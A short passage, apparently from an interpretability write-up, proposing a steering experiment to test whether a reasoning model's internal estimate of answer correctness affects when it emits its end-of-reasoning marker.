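An experiment could connect these findings by taking several runs on the same problem, some with right intermediate answers and some with wrong ones, and finding a direction that separates right from wrong. Because every run uses the same problem, the direction could not depend on the problem's difficulty. Steering along it just after the model has stated an answer would show whether the end marker becomes more likely when the model's estimate of correctness rises. The experimenter would then compare problems like group B with problems like group C. If the end marker were more likely on the hopeless ones, that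 would mean the model has some estimate of what further reasoning would gain.
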